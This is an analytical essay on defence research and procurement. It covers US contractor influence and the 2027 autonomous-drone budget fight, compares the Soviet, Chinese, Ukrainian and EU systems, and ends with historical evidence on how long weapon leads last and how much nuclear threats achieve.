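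With so few firms left, cancelling a weapon may close the only factory that could build the next one. GAO found that officials often award huge development contracts quickly, citing the need to preserve the industrial base. This concern is sometimes justified, since a new shipyard can take a decade to build. But a state is in a weak position to negotiate with a supplier it cannot do without. Boeing withdrew from the Sentinel competition in 2019, which left Northrop Grumman as the only bidder. On the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fees to encourage on-time delivery, but the contractor could deliver up to 60 days late and still collect part of the money.

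Many officials later work for the firms they used to buy from. Congress's auditors counted about 1,700 former senior and procurement officials of the Pentagon at 14 large contractors in 2019. An official who hopes for such a job may go easy on a future employer. Firms also hire these people because they understand how the Pentagon buys things, and the count does not show why each person was hired.

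Lobbying is growing fastest among newer companies. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, found that dozens of AI-focused defence companies spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, according to Defense Daily. Their spending had risen by more than 60% in a year, while spending by Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics had levelled off. The older firms still spend far more. *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* reports that the eight largest contractors spent $19.68 million in the second quarter alone, nearly six times the AI-focused group's quarterly average.

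Counts of AI lobbying rose in the late 2010s partly because companies began to describe existing analytics and targeting systems as AI, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.

Defence firms spend very little on lobbying compared with the value of the contracts at stake. A firm that spends $1 million on lobbying recovers that money, on average, if it raises its chance of earning $100 million in profit by one percentage point. Low spending is therefore not evidence of how much influence firms have.

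### Testing Eisenhower's warning

In his farewell address of January 1961, President Eisenhower warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" by the "military-industrial complex". He meant the combination of a large permanent military and a large arms industry, both new to the United States in peacetime, though he thought the country needed them. The rival view is that governments spend according to the threats they face and the strategy they choose, and that contractors mostly follow.

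American defence spending has fallen when threats receded, which should not happen if contractors drive it. It more than tripled between 1950 and 1953, when the Korean War began and fear of the Soviet Union grew. It fell by about a third in real terms between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, as the Soviet threat faded, and rose again after the attacks of September 2001. The mergers of the 1990s are also evidence that contractors did not drive spending, because companies that controlled the budget would hardly have let the Pentagon shrink their industry.

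If Eisenhower was right about the influence of the military-industrial complex, contractors with political weight should also survive. Eugene Gholz, a political scientist, tested this in *The Curtiss-Wright Corporation and Cold War-Era Defense Procurement* (2000). Curtiss-Wright, an aircraft maker, held more contracts by value during the Second World War than any company except General Motors. Yet the Air Force cancelled its last fighter in 1948, and the company sold its aircraft business. The case counts against Eisenhower's claim, but the Air Force then had about a dozen other aircraft makers to choose from, and it would find it much harder to let Lockheed fail today.

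One problem with explaining weapons programmes as responses to threats is that people who want the weapons can influence how the threat is judged. In the late 1950s Air Force officers, senators and journalists warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that suggested otherwise, but could not publish them. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. It had meanwhile sped up its missile programmes to meet a threat that people with an interest in missiles had helped to exaggerate.

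A current example is Project Meridian, a Pentagon study that will identify gaps in the armed forces' capabilities and propose solutions in a report due in January 2027. Its leaders include Elon Musk of SpaceX and Palmer Luckey of Anduril, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Both companies sell to the Pentagon, so contractors have access to the people who define threats, but this does not show that they have distorted the result.

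Threats therefore seem to explain the size of the defence budget better than contractors do. Eisenhower's warning applies more to which weapons the money buys and how long their programmes run. The 2027 budget request fits this pattern. The administration asked for nearly 50% more money after a war with Iran had depleted its munitions, while the largest contractors were not increasing their lobbying.

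### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Defense Secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, to offset China's greater numbers. Replicator was meant to move existing technology across the "valley of death" between prototype and purchase on the orders of senior officials. It started without its own budget line, so the Pentagon took part of the first year's money from other programmes.

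Replicator missed its target. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays. Some systems were unfinished, or existed only as concepts, when officials chose them. The Switchblade 600, an attack drone that the programme bought widely, cost about $100,000 each and struggled against electronic jamming. In exercises, software often failed to identify targets or to coordinate vehicles from different makers. Luckey thought the Pentagon could have managed the programme better and been clearer about its aims, but that the programme was not that bad overall. Pressure from senior leaders had resolved the funding and paperwork problems, but much of the technology was still not ready.

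In 2025 the Pentagon handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command, which has its own buying powers. DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much and more than thirteen times DARPA's 2025 budget. Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The other $53.6 billion depended on a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Republicans held both chambers, so in theory they could pass it alone.

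All of this was research money, although DAWG was supposed to supply drones in quantity. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps to plan the Pentagon's resources, argued at a briefing that drones now change within weeks, so it makes no sense to buy one fixed design for years. Using the research budget also lets officials buy small batches without waiting for a procurement line. But Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said at the same briefing that the roughly $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons would all go into existing systems and technologies. Much of the apparent rise in military research for 2027 would therefore have paid for finished products.

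Hurst also said a reconciliation bill was chosen because it gives the Pentagon more time to spend the money and suits one-off increases and fast-changing technology. Those features make it a poor basis for an industry, however. If a drone maker built a factory for a $54.6 billion programme and the budget returned to $1 billion the next year, it would lose the orders it needed to pay for the factory. Breaking Defense warned at the time that the request could be a one-year surge, because Democrats might win a chamber of Congress in November.

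### What Congress has left of the request

The plan was in trouble before the midterm elections. In June the House Appropriations Committee gave DAWG the $1 billion in the regular budget and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated" (MeriTalk, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). In July the House adopted a framework for a reconciliation bill by two votes, with $60 billion for defence, not the $350 billion the White House wanted (Mesa 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). Some Republicans objected that no spending cuts would pay for it, and others objected to the war with Iran (TPR 2026, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*). The Senate did not vote on a framework before the midterms. By late October defence officials and congressional staff were working on a total defence budget nearer $1.1 trillion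 than the $1.5 trillion the President had requested (Rainey 2026, *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*).

After the midterms, President Trump urged the Senate to pass the $350 billion before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said such a bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought a smaller bill might still cover the budget shortfall from operations in Venezuela and Iran.

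The Senate appropriators' bill saves part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular budget, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

| Stage | Money for DAWG |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 budget | $225.9 million |
| 2027 request, regular budget | $1 billion |
| 2027 request, reconciliation bill | $53.6 billion |
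| House committee bill, June 2026 | $1 billion |
| Senate committee bill, November 2026 | an additional $3 billion |

If the Senate's $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion requested, DAWG would get about 7% of what the Pentagon wanted, which is still almost eighteen times its 2026 budget. The same bill gives Golden Dome, the President's planned missile shield, $9.4 billion, more than half of its total request. Officials had revealed little about what DAWG did or how well it was doing, which gave appropriators little reason to trust it with more. The reconciliation package also included $46 billion for government-owned AI computing infrastructure, which now has no obvious source of funds either.

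On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, conceded that the large reconciliation bill was probably dead and said the administration was not considering that route for next year, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. He still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion through "different vehicles". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called that sum "a bare minimum" the same day. He argued that without the money "the companies will not invest", as Arab News' *US defense chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost* reports, which assumes that the state's budget influences whether firms invest.

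The stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December, and the House and Senate have not agreed how much to spend on defence. The White House has asked for the next stopgap to include exceptions for munitions, a new battleship and Golden Dome, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. Without its own exception, the drone effort would probably continue near its 2026 level until Congress passes a full budget.

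### A command to own the drones

The Pentagon kept reorganising the work as the money shrank. In July 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which Project Agincourt, led by Owen West, would prepare. Two weeks later, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, a Pentagon official said that a new task force in Special Operations Command would absorb DAWG, which had been in charge of the drone effort for about a year.

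The command would give prototypes an owner, which they usually lack. Special Operations Command is the closest precedent. Congress gave that command its own budget and buying powers in the 1980s, partly because the services had neglected its needs. An officer who commands drone units and controls money for drones has no missile programme to protect. The President can create a command and notify Congress within 60 days, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. But the Senate has to confirm its commander, and the budget and buying powers may need a new law. Until the new command has those powers, the Army, Navy and Air Force will keep most of the money and purchasing.

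A Pentagon memo of 30 November gives West's team until 31 December to consult Congress about the new powers and until 7 January to name a commander. It sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not act, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget line but weaker buying powers. The idea has less support in the House, where Rogers has signalled doubts (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*).

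A permanent command could also protect drones that deserve cancelling. It would have officers whose careers depended on the drones, a budget to defend each year and suppliers with reason to lobby for it. West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, seem aware of the danger. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that, in an October letter to industry, they promised to use competitions, exercises and combat to determine which systems they expand and which they cut. The letter gave no date for the first tests.

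## How the Soviet Union, China, Ukraine and the European Union organise it

The United States buys most of its new weapons under negotiated contracts from companies it does not own. The Soviet Union, by contrast, owned its weapons laboratories, factories and designs. China owns its largest weapons makers and is trying to bring in civilian firms as well. Ukraine gives small grants to start-ups and lets combat units choose much of what they buy. The European Union pays firms from several countries to develop weapons together, but its 27 national governments decide separately whether to buy them.

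### The Soviet system of orders

The Communist Party's leaders decided which major weapons the Soviet Union would develop, and from 1957 a Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the ministries that did the work. Each ministry ran one branch of industry, such as aircraft or shipbuilding, with its own research institutes, factories and design bureaus. A design bureau was a team of engineers that designed weapons and built prototypes, often under a famous chief such as the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. Separate factories then produced the weapons in quantity.

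A Soviet project to build a microwave truck would have started with a state order, which the design bureau could not refuse. The order typically named the bureau, its main suppliers and the deadline, and gave the project a claim on scarce materials. Military officers stationed at the factory inspected the output and could reject it. The state paid for everything and owned the result. An inventor received a certificate and a bonus but could not stop other factories from using the idea, so the disputes over patents and data rights that slow American contracts rarely arose.

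Soviet planners sometimes asked two bureaus to design rival aircraft and chose between them after trials. The losing bureau usually survived because its ministry kept paying its engineers. Getting new designs into production was harder. Officials judged factory managers mainly by output, which falls while workers learn to build a new design, so managers had good reason to keep making the old one.

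The system worked best when Stalin gave one project priority over all others, as he did with the atomic bomb. The physicist Igor Kurchatov had led a small project since 1943, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, most importantly Klaus Fuchs, also a physicist. Kurchatov could not tell colleagues where the information came from. According to a 1995 Carnegie Corporation of New York article on David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, he suggested promising ideas in seminars, and the other physicists then did the research independently. This took time but protected the project against errors and planted information.

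Soviet physicists were held back more by a shortage of uranium than by a lack of ideas. A reactor like the one in Chicago needed far more uranium than they could get, according to The New York Review of Books. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority and put Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge. Soviet teams shipped uranium out of occupied Germany and opened mines in eastern Europe, and prisoners built many of the plants. The first bomb exploded on 29 August 1949 with a force of about 22 kilotons. Soviet designers had used Fuchs's detailed descriptions to make a near copy of the Nagasaki bomb, according to the online history *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*.

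The American Nuclear Museum estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union six months to two years, and the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, estimates a year or two. On these estimates, the first Soviet test would otherwise have come between early 1950 and the summer of 1951. The later date seems a sensible upper limit because the second Soviet test, in September 1951, used the Soviet designers' own version, which was lighter and more powerful than the copy of the American bomb.

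Soviet engineers copied other weapons too. Several American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944 after raids on Japan, and Tupolev's bureau took one apart and had a copy flying by 1947. Soviet factories built about 13,000 MiG-15 fighters, which used a version of a jet engine that Britain had sold to Moscow. Copying a working foreign model suited a planned economy because officials knew the goal was possible and could set a deadline.

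Copying worked badly in computing. Soviet engineers had built good machines, including the BESM-6 of the 1960s, but different ministries made incompatible computers in small numbers. In the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The Soviet versions reached users in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling its successor. A delay of eight years matters little for a bomber that will fly for thirty, but the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years, so a chip eight years behind had a sixteenth as many. Computers also improve when many users find faults and write software, and Soviet secrecy kept most potential users away from the best machines.

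### China's conglomerates and their new competitors

China modelled its arms industry on the Soviet one and later turned the ministries that ran it into state-owned corporations. These include China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radars and other electronics, and NORINCO, which makes weapons for land forces. The corporations own their research institutes. The Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, runs the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and has a large part in deciding what it buys.

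Historically, only these corporations could bid for most major weapons orders, and the PLA usually chose one of them without a competition. For decades, Chinese rules set the price of most weapons at cost plus 5%, a kind of percentage fee that US law bans. Officials have been trying to replace this formula with target prices.

China's policy of military-civil fusion draws civilian firms and universities into military work, which is meant to bring in new technology and some competition. From 1978 Deng Xiaoping had instead encouraged arms factories to make civilian goods, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping set up a commission in 2017 to push it through.

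The best public evidence on the results is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The researchers collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used a language model to help sort the notices and checked a sample by hand. The contracts covered drones, translation software, simulators and much else, and went to 1,560 organisations. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two.

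| Supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Known value, $ million | Share of that value | Average contract, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | 242.9 | 63% | 747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | 100.8 | 26% | 170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | 43.4 | 11% | 161,438 |

The number of state-owned enterprises is the 338 minus the other two groups, and their contract count is derived from the average value. CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned enterprise. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned or had long-standing defence ties. The newer firms won many contracts, but these were small.

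In this study, a nontraditional vendor is a company that does not report state ownership on its website. This test is looser than the American one, and many such firms have state connections. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former engineer at a state aircraft institute, took large investments from two regional governments. It sold its TB-001 armed drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, in one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon. iFlytek Digital, the top nontraditional winner, with 20 contracts, belonged until 2021 to iFlytek, whose speech recognition helped the government build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet.

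The notices are a narrow sample, because the PLA does not publish classified contracts. Those with a stated value totalled $535.5 million over two years, less than 0.1% of SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending in that period. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of their recorded bids, about the same rate as state-owned enterprises, but each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the real rate is lower for all vendors. The study shows that newcomers can get into military AI, but not how much of the important work they do.

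The state also invests as a shareholder. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised some 690 billion yuan (about $95 billion) in three rounds, in 2014, 2019 and 2024. It buys stakes in chip makers and their suppliers. In 2025 its third round helped set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies. Most of this money falls outside defence R&D because the firms sell mainly to civilians. But the armed forces need chips too, and American export controls have cut off the best foreign ones.

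A shareholder can cover its losses on bad projects with the profits from good ones, as long as it picks enough good ones. Chinese officials have backed both successes and failures. The memory maker YMTC became a serious competitor to foreign firms, while Wuhan Hongxin planned a chip factory worth about 128 billion yuan and collapsed before production began. In 2022 investigators detained several people who had run the Big Fund. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI laboratories, was instead built with private money and grew out of a hedge fund.

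### Purges and the plan for 2026 to 2030

Corruption has disrupted weapons purchases as well as chip investments. SIPRI reported that the arms revenues of the largest Chinese companies fell by 10% in 2024, and NORINCO's by 31%, after corruption allegations led officials to postpone or cancel major contracts. Revenues rose by 3.2% in 2025, the slowest growth among the main arms-producing countries, according to Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2025*.

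In May 2026 a Chinese court gave suspended death sentences for corruption to two former defence ministers, one of whom, Li Shangfu, had earlier run the department that buys the PLA's equipment. Five of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission are now empty, according to Singh, in *How Xi Jinping's sweeping military purge echoed at a top Chinese leaders' meeting*. At that meeting, held in October, the Party announced disciplinary cases against 34 people, including 16 military figures and four leaders of nuclear, aerospace and other defence firms, according to Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026). The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* adds that they include a senior official of the commission for military-civil fusion, though its source is The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Party.

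The purges are weak evidence of how much money Chinese officials waste, because Xi may also be removing rivals. They haven't stopped the PLA from getting stronger. The Pentagon's December 2025 assessment found continued progress towards Xi's 2027 goals despite the disruption (Erickson 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*).

Private participation has been disappointing for years. The PLA's newspaper warned in 2019 that participation was slow or stalling in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still simplifying the certificates that civilian firms need, according to Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*. In the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, the government therefore promises "green channels", or fast lanes, for civilian technology that the armed forces could use. Tang reads such exceptional measures as a sign that the ordinary route is still blocked.

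The plan's defence chapters, in EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, also call for common military and civilian standards, better management of equipment purchases and faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces, but give no budget for any of this. Tang thinks the new plan may go better than earlier ones because detailed regulations came out alongside it and because officers have seen colleagues punished for disobeying. But fear of punishment may also make officials less willing to take a chance on an unknown start-up.

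### Ukraine's grants and points

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine needed cheap weapons faster than its old state factories could supply them. In 2023 the government set up Brave1, an organisation that gives grants to defence start-ups, arranges tests and runs an online marketplace. Brave1 and the armed forces have agreed on 53 priorities, and grants range from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias (about $12,000 to $190,000), depending on how far a project has progressed, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. In its first two and a half years Brave1 awarded more than 700 grants worth over 2.6 billion hryvnias (about $60 million), according to *Brave1 launches new grant programme for Ukrainian component manufacturers*. The average grant was about $90,000, roughly the size of the US Air Force's small feasibility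 awards.

In Ukraine, the armed forces help choose the weapons they will use. *EU4UA Defence Tech*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes an EU-funded grant programme worth €3.3 million. Applicants pass a defence assessment and make a pitch, and the selection committee includes the Defence Ministry and the General Staff. The grants can pay for protecting intellectual property, which firms generally keep. Ukraine also licenses designs its military developed, such as the Octopus interceptor drone.

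The larger reward for a manufacturer is an order. Combat units earn electronic points for hits that officials verify, usually from video, and for logistics and other missions. They spend the points on drones in Brave1's marketplace, and the state pays the manufacturer. Units will soon be able to buy components this way too. Drone crews can tell a manufacturer directly that Russian jammers now block a certain frequency, and it can change the radio in the next batch within weeks, whereas an American firm would often need a contract change first.

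In 2025 the Ukrainian government planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones for more than 110 billion hryvnias, over forty times the total grants Brave1 had made since it began. These orders give start-ups a very large prize to compete for, as in Rogerson's account of American procurement. Private investors have responded, putting $129 million into Ukrainian defence technology in 2025, twice the 2024 figure, according to Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine's Defense Tech Boom*.

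A points system favours results that can be filmed, such as a drone burning a truck, over those that may leave nothing to film, such as a jammer deterring an attack. Units that are already successful also get more equipment, which is efficient if they succeed through skill but wasteful if they simply hold an easier part of the front. Because hundreds of small makers supply the army, it has many incompatible models, many of which depend on Chinese parts.

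Much of this depends on the war. Ukraine can test weapons in combat every day, and soldiers will take a drone that often fails over no drone at all. Foreign aid covers much of Ukraine's civilian budget, so Kyiv can spend its own taxes on the army. A ceasefire would end many of the orders and the verified hits that earn points. The method also suits expendable weapons that a small team can build. Ukraine funds heavier industry in a more ordinary way. Six firms will expand explosives production in projects worth 944 million hryvnias, of which the state pays 620 million, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*.

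### The European Union's money and its 27 buyers

EU countries have kept defence mostly under national control, so the EU entered the field through industrial policy. The European Defence Fund has between €7 billion and €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, about a third of it for research and the rest for development. The European Commission, the EU's executive, draws up the yearly calls for proposals with a committee of national governments. A project normally needs at least three organisations from three countries, and the firms involved own the results. The fund can pay the whole cost of research but only 20% of the cost of a system prototype, before bonuses, so national governments or the firms must pay the rest.

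That comes to about €1 billion a year, some 6% of what EU members spend on defence R&D. Awarding the money is also slow. For the 2024 competition, firms applied by November 2024, the Commission chose 62 projects worth €910 million in April 2025, and the contracts were due by the end of that year.

The bigger problem comes after the prototype, when countries buy different designs. According to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, the EU has twelve types of battle tank, while the United States produces one. Each type needs its own development, spare parts and training. If a tank costs €3 billion to develop, development adds €10 million to the price of each tank when one army buys 300, but only €2 million when five armies buy 300 each. Governments know this, but they want jobs at home and disagree about what they need. In 1985 France left the joint fighter project that became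 the Eurofighter, partly because it wanted a lighter aircraft that could fly from a carrier, and built the Rafale instead.

The EU's newer schemes offer loans and grants to encourage governments to buy weapons together. Under Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which governments approved in May 2025, the Commission borrows up to €150 billion on financial markets and lends it to member states for up to 45 years. For a year, borrowers could use the loans to buy alone, but they must now normally buy with at least one other country. Components from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few partner countries may make up no more than 35% of a weapon's component costs. The European Defence Industry Programme, which runs from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, adds grants for production and joint purchasing.

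Cheap loans attract the governments that pay most to borrow. Poland received the largest allocation, nearly €44 billion. Germany, which has the EU's largest defence budget and can borrow cheaply on its own, did not apply. Two countries can also meet the rule by ordering the same existing missile, which lowers its price but does not produce a common design for the next one.

The combined revenues of the 27 European arms companies in SIPRI's ranking rose by 13% in 2025 to $182 billion, and revenues rose at every one of them. These figures include firms from Britain and other countries outside the EU.

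The EU has also started to borrow Ukraine's methods. BraveTech EU brings together the Commission, the European Defence Agency and Brave1. In its second phase, six teams test their technology, the best four receive €300,000 each to develop it further, and two winners receive €500,000 each, according to the European Defence Agency's *BraveTech EU*. The phase has a budget of €35 million until the end of 2028, about as much as the Defence Fund spends in two weeks.

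### Speed, scale, adoption and control

| | Speed | Scale | Adoption by the armed forces | Control over firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Four years to a bomb, slow to change products in peacetime | Very large runs of a few designs | The order usually provided for production | The state owned them |
| China | Fast for small AI contracts | Large, with most money going to conglomerates | Good for conglomerates, uncertain for newcomers | Ownership, shares and Party discipline |
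| Ukraine | Weeks for a change to a drone | Millions of cheap drones, few complex weapons | Units choose for themselves | Influence as the main customer |
| European Union | Over a year from application to contract | Small for research, large for loans | Depends on national governments | Conditions attached to money |

The speeds are hard to compare because the products differ so much. Changing a drone's radio takes weeks in any country that lets the maker do it, while building a uranium industry takes much longer anywhere. China's small AI contracts are the nearest match for Brave1's grants. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a later study of PLA documents that found short development deadlines, which allow quick and fairly cheap tests. The PLA has had no war in which to test the results.

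Militaries adopt new technology most successfully when the people who choose it also have the money to buy it. Ukrainian units can choose and buy technology within limits, and the Soviet leadership could do so for the whole country. The EU's institutions can choose projects but cannot order tanks. The Soviet leadership could also force weapons on soldiers who did not want them, which a Ukrainian unit with its own points can avoid.

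Owning a firm gives a state only limited control over it. The Chinese government appoints the heads of its conglomerates and can jail them, yet it took years to find out how much corruption surrounded its weapons purchases, because managers knew the real costs and had reason to hide them. American officials have the same problem when they buy from a sole supplier, though the punishments are weaker and the courts are better. Ukraine owns few of its new drone makers, but it became almost their only customer when it largely stopped arms exports after the invasion. It has since begun to allow sales abroad, and firms that can sell to other armies will find it easier to refuse the government's terms.

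## How far new weapons give a state power over its rivals

A weapon gives a state power abroad when it leads another government to make a concession or hold back from an attack. Research funding pays only for the first step toward that. Even if the Army's microwave truck works and Congress pays for it, the Army must still field enough trucks to matter and write doctrine for how brigades will use them. The rival must also lack an equal weapon, know this, and care enough to change its plans.

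A state may gain little power from a new military technology if it cannot produce enough of it or its forces are slow to adopt it. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it had fewer than a dozen of the cores they needed, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Changing doctrine can also take longer than developing the technology. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

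How much power a new weapon gives a state depends as much on what rivals believe about it as on the weapon itself. A weapon cannot deter rivals who don't know about it, but revealing it helps them copy it. Sometimes a rival understands a weapon better than its owner does. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, describes how Soviet theorists worked out that stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons together would overturn existing assumptions about war, and how American analysts then learned from the Soviet reaction. Even so, the United States kept relying on nuclear weapons, because too many people and organisations were committed to doing so.

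### How long leads have lasted

The table shows how long some technological leads lasted, from the first state's weapon until a rival had an equivalent one. It uses test dates for the two bombs and dates of service or use for the aircraft.

| Weapon | First state | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
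| Stealth combat aircraft | United States (F-117), 1983 | China (J-20), 2017 | 34 years |
| Armed drones | United States, October 2001 | Chinese-made drones in Iraqi and Nigerian service, 2015 | 14 years |

These figures depend heavily on which weapons are treated as equivalent. The first American hydrogen device needed a refrigeration plant and was far too big for an aircraft. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its force from fusion. If that bomb counts as equivalent, the American lead was nine months. The Soviet Union also dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft six months before the United States did, although the United States had had droppable hydrogen bombs in its arsenal since 1954.

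The figure for stealth probably overstates the American lead. The J-20 is a fighter, and its closest American counterpart, the F-22, entered service in 2005, about twelve years before it. The figure for the atomic bomb understates the lead, because the American advantage in numbers outlasted the monopoly. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five.

Governments also find it hard to tell when a lead will end. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, American officials tried hard to predict when the first Soviet bomb would come, yet it surprised even those whose forecasts had been roughly right.

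### What the atomic monopoly won

Japan surrendered in August 1945, days after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan. Historians disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration mattered more. Over the next four years, its monopoly on atomic weapons won the United States few visible concessions. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, helped communists take power across eastern Europe and, in June 1948, cut off the roads and railways to West Berlin.

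The US government moved B-29 bombers to Britain during the Berlin blockade, though they could not carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes that supplied the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The airlift, rather than a nuclear threat, defeated the blockade. Fear of the bomb may explain Stalin's restraint, but so may fear of another long war against a country with far more industry. Successful deterrence is hard to prove because the only evidence is that no attack happened, which can have other causes.

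Compellence, which means forcing a rival to do something, is easier to study because threats and demands leave records. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) looked for every case since 1945 in which a state backed a demand for change with a nuclear threat. They found ten threats and counted three as successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American demand that Soviet missiles leave Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. The bomb was not always the decisive cause of these successes. They left out the Berlin blockade because they classed it as deterrence.

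Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) analysed more than 200 military demands, whether or not anyone mentioned nuclear weapons, and concluded that nuclear states were no more successful than others, even against weaker nuclear powers. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. The gap is smaller if only other states' attempts since 1945 are counted, as 16 of those 69 succeeded, or 23%. Good Authority's *Why Nuclear Superiority Matters for Compellence* describes a reanalysis of the same data that found the nuclear balance does affect who succeeds.

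Downes and Glaser think both sides of this debate have neglected how crises begin. A government that expects a nuclear threat and doubts its own resolve will usually avoid the crisis. The governments that stay in are therefore determined ones, and knowing which has superior weapons helps little in predicting which will give way. But a government can't avoid a crisis because of a weapon it doesn't know about. Japan entered the war without knowing that it would face atomic bombs, and had to take them into account when it was already losing. If this is right, a new weapon has its greatest power to compel when a rival first learns of it, and loses some of that power once rivals consider it before they start a quarrel.

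### Who can copy a new weapon

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology and a military organisation able to change its recruiting, training and operations. An expensive innovation that fits existing units will spread to rich states, while a cheap one that disrupts existing units may spread faster among new forces than among established armies.

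The atomic bomb fits this theory well. It cost a great deal, but ordinary bomber crews could carry it after some extra training, so the Soviet Union needed money and materials more than a new kind of air force. Drones fit too, since Ukraine's new units have changed faster than the American services, which are only now planning a separate command for drones. The theory's weak point is how it measures an organisation's rigidity. In his study of suicide bombing by terrorist groups, Horowitz used an organisation's age as a sign of how rigid it was. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued, in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, that size would be a better measure. If researchers can choose the measure after seeing who adopted an innovation, they can make the theory fit almost any outcome.

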